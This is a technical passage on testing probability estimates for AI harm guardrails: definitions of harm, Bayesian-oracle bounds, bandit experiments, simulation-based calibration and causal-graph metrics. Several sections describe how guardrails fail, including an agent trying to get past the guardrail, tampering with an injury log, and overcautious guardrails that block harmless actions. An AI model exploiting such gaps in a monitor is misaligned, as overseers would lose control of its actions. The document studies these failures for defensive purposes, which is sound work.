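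If everyone agrees on the facts and the car's only options were the fence and the collision, the probability that it harmed Bob is 0 on one definition and 1 on the other. Anyone who asks a model for this probability has to specify both the definition and the default. Beckers and colleagues point out that a waiter who gets no tip is plausibly harmed in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

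Under Richens and colleagues' definition, a doctor who follows the clinical guidelines causes no harm when the patient has a rare allergic reaction, provided the guidelines are the default, because the doctor took the default action. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that the causal definition labels some harmless actions as harmful, and that it takes too much computation except in small models. To handle cases like the drone, Richens and colleagues use an extended definition that follows particular causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing the paths gives the modeler too much freedom over the result.

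### A cautious theory in place of an accurate probability

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) leaves the definition of harm open, requiring only that it be a yes-or-no event to which each theory about the world assigns a probability, given an action and its context. Because nobody knows which theory is true, the paper's guardrail is meant to calculate a number at least as high as the true theory's probability of harm, and it blocks the action if that number exceeds a limit.

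Their simplest method multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm it gives. The theory with the largest product is the cautious theory, and the guardrail uses that theory's harm probability. For example:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Harm probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

B is the cautious theory, so the guardrail uses 0.20, while the ordinary posterior average is about 0.11. This bound is high enough if A or B is true, but it fails if C is true, because the real risk is then 0.90.

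Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such failures stop once there are enough data. The observations must be independent draws from one fixed distribution. The true theory must be on a countable list of candidates and have a prior above zero, and no two candidates may give the same distribution over observations. The true theory's posterior weight then approaches 1, so from some point on it is always the largest. After that, a different theory can have the largest product only if it gives a higher probability of harm than the true theory does. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, and a user can't tell from the table whether the true theory has the largest posterior weight yet.

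When an agent learns as it goes, its observations are not independent, so the paper gives another bound for that case. The guardrail ranks the theories from highest to lowest weight and keeps each theory whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that theory and those ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm probability among the theories it kept. With α = 0.1, it drops C and gives 0.20, and with α = 0.04, it keeps C and gives 0.90.

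This bound holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is less than δ times the true theory's prior. It holds because the true theory rarely makes very bad predictions about data it generated. The chance that its posterior weight ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

The condition requires a very small α. If the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and the user accepts a 5% chance of failure, α must be below 0.0005. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit of description, a theory 100 bits long has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and α would have to be smaller still. The guardrail would then have to include a vast number of theories with almost no support, and nearly any action would probably be dangerous under some of them.

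### The exploding bandit

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it doesn't know. Each of the ten actions had ten random features that were either 0 or 1. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted, and an action's average reward was the number of counted features equal to 1. Each reward included random noise with variance 1. The agent started with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible strings and updated them after each reward.

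The bandit exploded, ending the episode, if a reward exceeded a threshold set near the average reward one would expect from the best action, so the highest-reward actions were dangerous. Otherwise the episode ended after 25 steps, or earlier if the guardrail rejected every action.

The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for different guardrails and limits on the estimated risk. One guardrail used the hidden string and had almost no explosions when the limit was low enough. At a limit of 0.1, explosions were common even with this guardrail, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. A guardrail that used the posterior average had no explosions at low limits but many at higher ones, and it generally earned less than the first.

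The ranked bound rarely rejected an action when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The guardrail based on the largest product was about as conservative as the ranked bound with a low α, although the experiment violated that guardrail's assumptions of independent data and distinct theories.

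In a separate run of 10,000 episodes with random actions, no blocking and no endings from explosions, the researchers checked how often the ranked bound overestimated the true risk. With 1,024 equally likely strings, the theorem guarantees a rate of at least 1 − 1,024α, which guarantees nothing once α reaches about 0.001. For larger values of α, the bound held much more often than guaranteed. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low, so the good overall rate came from less dangerous actions. An examiner who reported only the overall rate would miss these underestimates, which are the failures that matter most.

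We also learn little about unrecorded harm from the experiment, because an explosion depends only on the reward, which the agent sees. Any two strings that predict the same rewards therefore also predict the same explosions.

### Harm that is missing from the data

The theory allows for harm that the data never record. The system can learn from the data which states of the world an action leads to, while something else determines which of those states are harmful. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest that a language model could make that judgment, "perhaps unreliably". More data about the world would improve the system's forecasts of states but would not correct a mistaken judgment about which ones are harmful.

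They also consider a case in which the factory keeps an injury log that could fail. On one theory, "harm" means an injury, and on another it means an entry in the log. Both theories make the same predictions as long as the log is accurate, so the ratio of their weights stays the same as in the prior. Suppose the log-entry theory has a weight of 0.9 and the injury theory 0.1, and the controller is considering an action that might injure someone and also disable the log. The probability of harm is 0.05 under the log-entry theory and 0.40 under the injury theory.

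The products are 0.045 and 0.040, so the simplest method uses a harm probability of 0.05, and adding accurate log entries won't change that. The method's theorem doesn't apply because the two theories give the same distribution over observations. The ranked bound doesn't require those distributions to differ. With any α below 0.1, it keeps both theories and uses the higher harm probability, 0.40.

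This protection may fail if the log fails. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues show that, with probability approaching 1 as α approaches 0, the ranked bound keeps both theories for as long as the log has never failed. If tampering with the log also counts as harm under the injury theory, the system can try to avoid the first instance of tampering. But if an injury ever goes unrecorded, the missing entry is evidence for the log-entry theory, and the injury theory may lose so much weight that the guardrail drops it.

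Even with perfect records, a similar problem arises when theories differ about who would have been fine without an action. Two theories can put the share of machines harmed by restarts at 0.10 and 0.30 yet predict the same results for every experiment. A guardrail that keeps both theories has to use 0.30 permanently. The trial gives the same 20% upper bound on harm for the mild and risky drugs, so a guardrail with a limit of 15% would block the mild drug, which harms nobody and saves 30 patients in every 100.

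Richens and colleagues recommend an upper bound like this when the causal model is unknown, because it ensures that an agent never exceeds a chosen ratio of harm to benefit. Anyone who adopts it should count the harmless actions it blocks. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still imply that harmless actions are harmful. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behavior to give the system evidence against such theories.

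### Checking an upper bound

An upper bound on the probability of harm is easier for a model to provide than an accurate estimate, because it only has to be high enough. But it still depends on the theories' weights. In the earlier example with theories A, B and C and α = 0.1, if a neural network estimates the weights as 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 instead of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the guardrail drops B as well as C, and its bound falls from 0.20 to 0.02. The examiner therefore has to test posterior fidelity for the theories themselves, especially the less likely ones that predict harm.

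How the designers divide up the theories also matters. If B is split into ten nearly identical theories with a weight of 0.025 each, the guardrail drops all ten and again reports 0.02, although the posterior average is still 0.11. The theorem still holds, because each of the ten has a smaller prior and so requires a smaller α. But a designer who set α without noticing the split would lose the protection.

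Even if the guardrail weights every theory correctly, it has to find the most dangerous one among those it should keep. If it misses that theory, its estimate of the probability of harm will be too low. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warn that approximating the ranked set of theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

A direct test needs problems in which the examiner knows the true probability of harm. For each level of true risk, the examiner can count how often the bound is too low and how many harmless actions the guardrail blocks. The second count is needed because a guardrail whose bound is always 1 would never be too low, but it would block every harmless action. The examiner needs a separate test of whether the results carry over to new kinds of questions. The examiner should also include actions chosen by an agent trying to get past the guardrail, since such an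 agent will tend to find cases where the bound is too low that a random sample could easily miss.

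## Tests in simulated worlds where the hidden answer is known

An examiner can't open the factory's machines, but can write a simulator, a program that invents machines and records which of them are faulty. The simulator draws a hidden state from a prior and generates data from that state, so the examiner always has a known answer to mark against.

For the machine with the alarm, each trial has four steps:

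1. The program makes the machine faulty with probability 0.10 and records the result.
2. It sounds the alarm with probability 0.8 if the machine is faulty and 0.2 if it is working.
3. The examiner tells the model the prior, the alarm rates and whether the alarm sounded, and asks for the probability of a fault.
4. The examiner compares the answer with the recorded state.

In 1,000 trials we would expect 260 alarms, 80 of them from faulty machines, and 740 silent machines, 20 of them faulty. Each trial ends with a 1 or a 0, so the examiner can score the answers the same way as forecasts of rain.

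The same method works for causal theories. A log of the bearing's temperature and vibration can't show which one causes the other, but a simulator can make heat the cause in 70% of cases, generate a log for each case, and hide the cause from the model. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compares models this way. It draws a model, then its parameters, then a dataset, and trains a neural network to estimate how probable each model is given the dataset.

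### Why the exact posterior gets the best average score

The usual score in this field is the log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true state. It is measured in nats. A model that reports a 0.31 chance of a fault has a log loss of 1.17 nats if the machine is faulty and 0.37 if it is working.

Write θ for the hidden state, x for the data, p(θ | x) for the exact posterior and q(θ | x) for the model's report. Among all the trials that produce the same data x, the hidden states occur with frequencies p(θ | x), because the simulator draws states from the prior and data from the likelihood. The average loss over those trials is therefore

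−Σ p(θ | x) log q(θ | x) = −Σ p(θ | x) log p(θ | x) + Σ p(θ | x) log [p(θ | x) / q(θ | x)].

The first term on the right is the entropy of the exact posterior, which measures how uncertain someone should still be after seeing x. It doesn't depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the report from the exact posterior, which is never negative. Averaging over all the datasets that the simulator produces gives

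expected log loss = average entropy of the exact posterior + expected Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The exact posterior has the lowest expected loss, and any other model's expected loss is higher by its expected divergence from that posterior. In the machine example, the exact posterior probabilities are about 0.31 after an alarm and 0.03 after silence, and their expected loss is 0.252 nats.

Forecasts of further readings from the bearing could not distinguish models that gave heat a probability of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.99. With simulated logs and score-equivalent priors, their expected losses are 0.693, 0.611 and 1.389 nats respectively, so the faithful answer, 0.7, has the lowest. The examiner put 0.7 into the simulator, so this result doesn't make it a good guide to real bearings.

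Researchers also use this loss for training. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a program simulates throws of a ball at random angles, with random wind and measurement error, and records how far each one goes. After training on 1,000 simulated throws, a network can return a distribution over angles for a new distance. For 13 meters, it finds two separate ranges of angles, one low and one high. This is amortized inference, meaning that the network learns from many simulated cases and then produces a posterior for new data in one pass.

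The average loss ranks models, but it usually doesn't show how far any of them is from the exact posterior. Suppose two models have expected losses of 0.31 and 0.29 nats. The entropy is the same for both, so the second model's expected divergence is 0.02 nats smaller. But that divergence could be 0 or 0.2, depending on the entropy, which generally can't be calculated without the exact posterior. If the hypotheses form a discrete list, entropy can't be negative, so the divergence is at most 0.29. This bound fails for continuous quantities because the corresponding entropy can be negative.

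The average also gives little weight to rare cases. Suppose a model is exact except on one dataset in 10,000, where it reports a 0.001 chance of a hazard and the exact posterior is 0.5. The mistake adds less than 0.0003 nats to the model's expected loss. Someone using the model as a guardrail would give the mistake much more weight than the average does.

### Ranking the hidden value among the model's guesses

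Simulation-based calibration checks whether a model's posteriors have the right location and width, without using the exact posterior. For the thrown ball, it goes like this:

1. Draw an angle from the prior, say 40 degrees.
2. Simulate a throw at that angle and record the distance.
3. Give the model only the distance, and draw 99 angles from the posterior it reports.
4. Count how many of the 99 are below 40 degrees. This count is the rank of the hidden angle, and it can be anything from 0 to 99.
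5. Repeat with new angles, usually hundreds of times or more, and plot a histogram of the ranks.

Among simulated throws that go a certain distance, the hidden angle is a random draw from the exact posterior for that distance. If the model's posteriors are exact, its 99 angles are draws from the same distribution, so the hidden angle is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. This is true at every distance, so the whole histogram should be flat apart from chance variation.

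Different errors give the distribution of ranks different shapes. The table shows how often the hidden value falls in different parts of the ranking, assuming that the exact posterior is a bell curve.

| Model's posterior | Lowest tenth of ranks | Middle fifth | Highest tenth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Half as wide as it should be | 26% | 10% | 26% | U |
| Twice as wide as it should be | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | Hump |
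| Right width, but centered one standard deviation too low | 1% | 12% | 39% | Tilted upward to the right |

A U-shaped histogram means the model is overconfident, because the hidden value often falls outside nearly all of its guesses. A hump-shaped one means the model is less certain than the data allow. If the histogram rises to the right, the model's guesses are generally too low, and if it falls to the right, they are generally too high.

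A yes-or-no hypothesis has only two values, so many of the model's draws will equal the true state. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) choose the rank at random among the tied positions and prove that the ranks are still uniform if the posterior is correct.

A failed test doesn't show whether the fault is in the model's reasoning, the simulator's code, or the description of the problem. If an examiner accidentally told a language model that working machines set off the alarm 30% of the time, but the simulator used 20%, the model would fail even if it applied Bayes' rule perfectly.

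### Coverage of regions

A model's probabilities can be correct for each of several hidden quantities but wrong about how those quantities are related. Modrák and colleagues simulated two quantities with a correlation of 0.8 and tested a posterior that had the correct distribution for each but treated them as independent. The ranks for both quantities were flat, but the ranks for their sum, difference and product soon showed the error.

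Coverage tests check all the quantities together. A 90% highest-density region is the smallest region that contains 90% of the model's posterior probability. The examiner simulates many cases and counts how often the true values fall inside the model's region. This frequency estimates the expected coverage, which is 90% for an exact posterior. A model with lower coverage is overconfident, and one with higher coverage is called conservative.

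Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* that a coverage test is a rank test. The true values lie inside the 90% region when the model gives them a higher density than at least about a tenth of its own draws. Ranking the true values among the draws by density therefore checks coverage at every level at once.

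TARP (tests of accuracy with random points) ranks by distance instead. For each simulated case, the examiner picks a random reference point and works out what fraction of the model's draws are closer to that point than the true values are. If the posterior is exact, this fraction is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, for the same reason that ranks are uniform. The test needs only draws, so it suits a model that can generate plausible values but can't easily calculate their density.

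### A calibrated model that ignores the alarm

A model that has learned nothing from the data can pass all of these tests. If 10% of the machines are faulty, a model that gives every machine a 0.10 chance of being faulty is perfectly calibrated, like a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day.

To see how it gets through a rank test, let the examiner take one draw for each machine from the model's answer, so that the draw is "faulty" with probability 0.10. Among 1,000 machines, the expected disagreements between the true state and the draw are:

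| | True state faulty, draw working | True state working, draw faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounded (260 machines) | 72 | 18 |
| Alarm silent (740 machines) | 18 | 72 |
| All machines | 90 | 90 |

With an exact posterior, the two kinds of disagreement would be equally common in each row. Here they are very unequal in both rows, but the test uses only the total, where the two errors cancel. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) gives the same explanation for why calibration tests can't prove that a posterior is correct.

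Under the log score, the model's expected loss is 0.325 nats, against 0.252 for the exact posterior. The difference of 0.073 is the average information the alarm provides about the fault. With 1,000 simulated machines, the measured difference would have a standard error of only about 0.012, so the model's flaw would be easy to detect.

An examiner can calculate the 0.325 without knowing the 0.252, because whoever wrote the simulator chose the prior. The 0.325 is a useful baseline. If a model does no better than the prior, either it failed to use the data or the data contain almost no information about the hypothesis. A more accurate model would show that the data do contain information, but they may contain it even if no such model is found.

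Calibration tests can't show whether the data are informative enough to determine a model's parameters. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which fits a statistical model to decisions made by language models, reports a test with 999 simulated datasets. The ranks were uniform for each parameter, which is strong evidence against many kinds of programming error. But the data only weakly determined two of the parameters jointly. The rank test didn't reveal this because the posterior was appropriately wide, and so wasn't miscalibrated.

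A model can also pass while using only some of the data. Suppose each machine has two independent alarms and the model uses only the first. It gives a probability of 0.31 when that alarm sounds and 0.03 when it doesn't. Both match the frequencies, so checking calibration alone would not reveal that the model ignored the second alarm.

### Test quantities that depend on the data

Simulation-based calibration can catch a model that simply returns the prior if testers rank both the hidden parameters and a test quantity that depends on the data. Modrák and colleagues recommend the likelihood as that quantity. Many researchers had believed that the method could never catch such a model, but Modrák and colleagues showed that it failed to because testers had ranked only the hidden parameters.

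For each machine, the examiner computes the likelihood of the true state and of the model's draw, meaning the probability of that machine's data under each state. After an alarm, the likelihood is 0.8 for "faulty" and 0.2 for "working". After silence, these values are swapped. The true state has the higher likelihood in 72 + 72 = 144 of the 1,000 cases, and the draw has it in 18 + 18 = 36. With an exact posterior, these totals would be equal. The likelihood reverses the comparison for silent machines, so the two errors add up instead of canceling.

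Modrák and colleagues tried this on simulated datasets with two unknown averages. When the posterior was just the prior, the likelihood-based ranks showed large discrepancies after a few simulations. When the posterior left out one of three data points, large discrepancies appeared after about 20 simulations. When it left out one of 20 points, the likelihood of the whole dataset showed only a small discrepancy even after 1,000 simulations, but the likelihood of the omitted point alone revealed the problem relatively quickly. A tester would need a reason to suspect that point or would have to try every point.

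In theory, one test quantity can detect any error. It is the density ratio

g(θ, x) = p(θ | x) / q(θ | x),

the exact posterior divided by the model's. Modrák and colleagues prove that a model passes the idealized test with this quantity, which assumes unlimited simulations and draws, only if its posterior is exact except in cases that have zero probability. The obvious difficulty is that calculating g takes the exact posterior, and someone who had that could just compare it with the model's answer.

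The theorem helps explain why the likelihood works so well. If a model ignores all the data and returns the prior, then g is the exact posterior divided by the prior, which by Bayes' rule is the likelihood divided by the overall probability of the data. For any one dataset, g therefore puts the hypotheses in the same order as the likelihood does. Ranks depend only on that order, so for such a model the likelihood is as good as the perfect test quantity.

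The likelihood can be useless for detecting other errors. In the bearing example, the logs are equally probable whether heat or vibration is the cause, so the likelihood can't reveal a wrong probability for the causal direction. Ranking the direction itself would reveal the error, because the simulator chose heat in 70% of cases. An examiner should therefore use several test quantities. Also, many scientific simulators can be run, but nobody can calculate their likelihood.

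Modrák and colleagues say they found it hard to think of realistic mistakes that checking a few well-chosen quantities would not detect. They were considering coding errors and faults in sampling algorithms. A large neural network might fail in less familiar ways, so their experience is weaker evidence for such networks.

### Testing the answer to one particular case

Someone who has to act on a single probability wants to know whether it is right for the dataset they have. The tests described so far average over all the datasets the simulator produces, so good results on common datasets can hide a bad result on that one.

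The examiner can simulate many more cases and keep only those whose data resemble the real data, such as machines whose alarm sounded. This is valid if the selection depends only on the data, because the exact posterior for each dataset then stays the same. Selecting cases by their hidden state would change it. The model that always answers 0.10 fails this test, because 31% of the machines with alarms are faulty. With richer data, close matches are rare, and Modrák and colleagues warn that dividing the simulations into many groups leaves few in each and produces false positives from repeated testing.

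The local classifier two-sample test (L-C2ST) replaces the matching with a second network, a classifier. The examiner takes pairs from the simulator, each with a dataset and its true hidden state, and then makes another pair for each dataset with a state drawn from the model's posterior. The classifier learns to tell the two kinds of pair apart. If the model's posterior is exact for some dataset, the best possible classifier can only guess, so it gives a probability of 0.5 to every state paired with that dataset. The examiner measures how far the classifier's output for the real data is from 0.5.

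For the model that always outputs 0.10, a well-trained classifier given "alarm, faulty" puts the probability that the pair came from the simulator at about 0.75, because the true frequency is 0.31, the model's is 0.10, and 0.31 / (0.31 + 0.10) ≈ 0.75. That is odds of about 3 to 1, which is the density ratio g for that state. The classifier therefore estimates the perfect test quantity from labeled examples, without anyone calculating the exact posterior.

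But the estimate depends on the quality of the classifier. If the classifier was trained on few simulated datasets like the real one, or is too simple to detect the difference, it will output something near 0.5 and the model will pass. An examiner can guard against this by deliberately distorting the model's answers and checking that the classifier detects the change.

*Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026) instead concentrates the simulations near the real case. It draws hidden values from a region around the posterior for the observed data, generates new data from them, and checks the ranks. This is in effect ordinary simulation-based calibration with an artificial prior, so the method under test must use that prior too.

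### Overconfidence with a correct simulator

In 2021, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues showed in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* that the methods then in use often failed these tests, even when the simulator was correct. They tested neural and older sampling-based methods on seven problems, including the spread of an infection, a queue, and the masses of two colliding black holes. Training used between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations.

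Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. The overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations, but using many didn't always eliminate it. Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks gave higher coverage than the average single network, though some of these ensembles were still overconfident.

Hermans and colleagues also found that amortized methods are easier to test. A trained network can process thousands of simulated cases with little computation, and they used at least 5,000 per test. Methods that start again for each dataset needed so much computation that the researchers managed only 300, and on some problems none. A language model that answers each question separately is like the trained network in this respect, since an examiner can give it thousands of invented cases with only the usual computation for each answer.

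The overconfidence comes partly from overfitting. The exact posterior minimizes the loss averaged over unlimited simulations, but training uses a limited number. A flexible network can lower its training loss by concentrating probability around the hidden values in its training simulations, which makes its posteriors too narrow for new cases. Tests therefore have to use simulations that were not used in training.

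Recent methods do better, with exceptions. In *OneFlowSBI*, Nautival, Ju and colleagues (2026) trained a single network for each of ten standard problems, using at most 30,000 simulations, and checked its calibration on 1,000 new cases per problem. Coverage was close to the stated level on eight problems. The network was slightly overconfident on a ninth, where it had to work from raw yes-or-no data.

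It was clearly overconfident on the tenth, which adds many irrelevant numbers to the SLCP problem. In SLCP, five hidden parameters determine a bell-shaped distribution, and the network sees only four points from it. The exact posterior has a complicated shape even without the irrelevant numbers. This failure is a concern for querying a model about real situations, where most of the available information is irrelevant. *GenSBI* (Amerio, 2026) reports good calibration with another set of methods in every configuration tested, but these results come from the software's developer and are on standard benchmarks.

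Among recent experiments, the one in *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (Gloeckler, Manzano-Patrón and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing causal theories. A network is given noisy points on a curve and has to infer which formula produced them. Each formula combines components from a library, and each possible combination is a separate hypothesis. The largest library allowed about 10³⁰ combinations, so 24 hours of training could cover only a tiny fraction of them.

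Simulation-based calibration gave good results even for very large libraries. But a separate measure showed that the distance from the Bayesian posterior grew at the largest sizes, which calibration alone would not have revealed. A bigger network reduced the problem.

### Methods that aim to be conservative

Hermans and colleagues argue that a scientist should prefer a posterior that is too wide to one that is too narrow. A narrow one may rule out the true value and send research in the wrong direction, while a wide one only fails to rule out some wrong values. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) develops two ways to avoid posteriors that are too narrow. The first, balancing, adds a term to the training objective that discourages overconfidence. The second averages over many plausible settings of the network's weights, and it also works when simulations are scarce.

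Laplante and colleagues compared balancing with standard training and with two other conservative methods. The first, coverage regularization, penalizes incorrect coverage. The second, their own, minimizes the worst average loss over all distributions close to the training sample. In practice, it adds a penalty when slight changes in the hidden values or the data change the loss sharply, as happens when a network concentrates probability around its training cases.

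The four test problems were SLCP (simple likelihood, complex posterior), a predator-prey model, Two Moons (whose posterior consists of crescents), and the joint positions of a robot arm.

| Training method | SLCP | Predators and prey | Two Moons | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Overconfident | Overconfident | Close to correct, but sometimes varies between runs | Close to correct, but sometimes varies between runs |
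| Balancing | Conservative | Overconfident with few simulations | Conservative, too much so with many simulations | Overconfident with few simulations, too conservative with many |
| Coverage regularization | Not reliably conservative | Mostly conservative | Mostly conservative | Mostly conservative, but some runs failed |
| Worst-case loss | Conservative | Slightly overconfident with 1,024 simulations | Nearly correct | Nearly correct |

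The worst-case method also had the lowest log loss overall, so its better coverage did not come just from vague answers. But none of the four methods had correct or conservative coverage in every setting. The comparison may somewhat understate how well standard training performs, because Laplante and colleagues left out early stopping, a common precaution against overfitting, to isolate the effect of the training objectives.

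The last experiment used 1,000 computationally demanding simulations of the universe, 900 for training and 100 for testing, to infer the density of matter and how unevenly it is spread. Standard training produced severely overconfident probabilities. Having so few simulations is realistic, since the most detailed simulators often require so much computation that researchers can run them only a limited number of times.

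Coverage is a poor target for tuning such methods. When Laplante and colleagues strengthened their penalty, the error in 95% coverage kept falling almost steadily, even after the posteriors had become too wide and the log loss on new cases had begun to rise. An examiner should check both coverage and log loss, because a model can improve its coverage by making its posteriors less informative.

Users can also correct a model after training. If its 90% regions contain the truth only 80% of the time and its 97% regions contain it 90% of the time, a user can relabel the 97% regions as 90% regions. Hermans and colleagues suggest this fix, and *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) extends simulation-based calibration to adjust bad intervals as well as find them. But a correction based on averages fixes only average errors, so it would not change the model that always answers 0.10, which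 is already perfectly calibrated.

A conservative posterior can understate the risk of harm. When the bearing's temperature is 2, the exact posterior for its vibration is a bell curve centered on 2 with a standard deviation of 1, which puts the probability of damage (a reading above 1) at 0.84. A model that doubles the standard deviation has wider regions and would count as conservative in a coverage test, but it puts the probability of damage at only 0.69. A guardrail that blocks actions when the probability of damage is above 0.75 would therefore block an action in this case if it used the exact posterior, but allow it if it used the conservative one.

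## Comparison with exact posteriors on small problems

A simulator gives the examiner only one hidden state per dataset, which is weak evidence of whether a particular probability was right. Suppose a model reports a 0.36 chance of a fault after an alarm, when the exact posterior is 0.31. This error raises the model's expected Brier penalty by only 0.0025, so the examiner would need about 1,400 machines with alarms before the expected difference reached twice its standard error. If the examiner can calculate the exact posterior, one machine is enough to detect the 0.05 error.

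Exact calculation gives the whole target distribution for each dataset, so the examiner can measure the error directly, even on a rare dataset. It also gives the entropy that the examiner must subtract from the expected log loss to find the model's expected divergence.

The drawback is that the exact posterior can be computed only for small problems, and the number of possible causal graphs grows quickly with the number of variables. There are 29,281 ways to connect five variables with arrows without making a loop, 3.8 million for six variables, and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten. *Variational Causal Networks* (Annadani, Rothfuss and colleagues, 2021) lists every graph only for problems with up to four variables, and *Joint Causal Structure and Cluster Discovery Using Variational Inference* (2026) stops at the same number. For larger graphs, researchers rely on scores that don't need the exact posterior,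 and they can use small problems to check whether those scores work.

### Testing the scores on five variables

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues made this check for methods that take a dataset and return a distribution over causal graphs. They drew random graphs with five variables and generated data from linear equations with Gaussian noise. The five noise variances were equal in the identifiable case but differed in the non-identifiable case, so that even unlimited data would narrow the graphs only to a Markov equivalence class. Each dataset had 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 readings of the variables. They ran each method 60 times, from three random starting points on each of 20 datasets.

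They then scored the results with eight standard metrics. The best known is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of arrows that someone would have to add, remove or reverse to turn one graph into another. For a method that returns a distribution, researchers average the distance between the true graph and graphs drawn from that distribution. Another, the AUROC, is the chance that an arrow in the true graph gets a higher probability than an arrow absent from it, with ties counting half. Other metrics measure how well the inferred models predict new data, including data from interventions.

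The researchers measured each method's distance from the exact posterior using the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar draws are within each distribution with how similar they are across the two. It is zero if the distributions are identical.

With only five readings, the exact posterior scored worse on the standard metrics than some of the methods that approximate it. Someone choosing a method by these scores could therefore choose an approximation over the exact posterior.

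The researchers also ranked the methods by each metric and compared the rankings. With five readings in the non-identifiable case, the rankings by graph metrics had little or no relation to the ranking by distance from the exact posterior over graphs. The relation was only slightly stronger in the identifiable case. With 100 readings the rankings agreed more, especially in the identifiable case. Rescaling the variables to have roughly equal variances didn't change this pattern much.

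Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues explain this by the entropy of the exact posterior. When there is plenty of data and the graph is identifiable, nearly all the probability is on one graph, so a method that is close to the true graph is also close to the posterior. With little data, or several equivalent graphs, the posterior is spread out, and a method can be close to the true graph but far from the posterior. These are also the cases where people have the most reason to want a posterior instead of a single best guess.

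In the non-identifiable case, the exact posterior calculation used a different prior over slopes and noise levels from the one that generated the data. The researchers acknowledge this and say the calculation is still valid. It does give the exact posterior for its own prior, but an exact posterior is guaranteed the best average proper score only if its prior matches the simulator's. The mismatch may therefore explain part of the exact posterior's poor results, although the graph metrics would be a problem even if the priors matched.

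### Why an overconfident answer can score better

A small example from the same study shows the trouble. It scores three different distributions over graphs against one true graph:

| | Expected SHD (lower is better) | Expected SHD between equivalence classes (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | AUPRC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.5375 |
| Scenario 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.775 |
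| Scenario 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.2625 |

The AUPRC also measures how well the probabilities separate true arrows from absent ones. If the graph is not identifiable, the exact posterior is the distribution in scenario 1, no matter how much data there is. But scenario 2 has a better expected SHD, AUROC and AUPRC, so an approximation that happened to produce it would seem to improve on the exact posterior.

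The bearing gives the same numbers in the first two columns. Suppose heat causes vibration, but the data can't show this and the exact posterior is 0.5 for each direction. A model that gives the true direction a probability of w has an expected SHD of 1 − w, because the wrong graph needs one reversal. The exact posterior therefore scores 0.5, while a model that reports 0.75 for the true direction gets a lower, and so better, score of 0.25, even though it had no evidence for its extra confidence. If vibration had been the cause, the same model would have scored 0.75.

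One might hope that this luck would average out over many bearings. It does if the two directions are equally common, since every value of w then has an average score of 0.5. But if heat is the cause in 70% of cases, the average score is

0.7(1 − w) + 0.3w = 0.7 − 0.4w.

The exact posterior, 0.7, scores 0.42, while a model that is always certain of heat scores better, at 0.30. The Brier penalty reverses this order, giving the exact posterior 0.21 and the certain model 0.30.

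The same thing happens with any number of graphs. Let q(G) be the reported probability of graph G, and let d(G) be the average distance from G to the true graph when the true graph is drawn from the exact posterior. The expected score is the sum of q(G) × d(G) over all graphs, which is lowest when all the probability is on the graph with the smallest d(G). Expected SHD is therefore not a proper scoring rule.

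One of the study's prediction metrics has the same flaw. It averages the log probabilities that the inferred models give to new data, which favors putting all the weight on one model. Taking the logarithm of the average probability instead would give a proper score for the forecast.

*Generative Flow Networks* (2025) states the general objection that a Bayesian method is meant to approximate the posterior faithfully, not to recover the true graph. It adds that SHD tends to favor graphs with very few arrows. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues found a method that could benefit from this, because it returned a graph with no arrows on one family of graphs when there were few data.

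### Partial repairs

Annadani and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the exact posterior does not necessarily get a perfect expected SHD or AUROC. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) notes that graphs equivalent to the true one generally don't get the best possible score either, so it compares equivalence classes instead. This stops the metric from penalizing a method for uncertainty that observational data can't remove. But all three scenarios in the table score a perfect 0 on that metric, so it doesn't measure whether a method has divided the probability correctly within the class.

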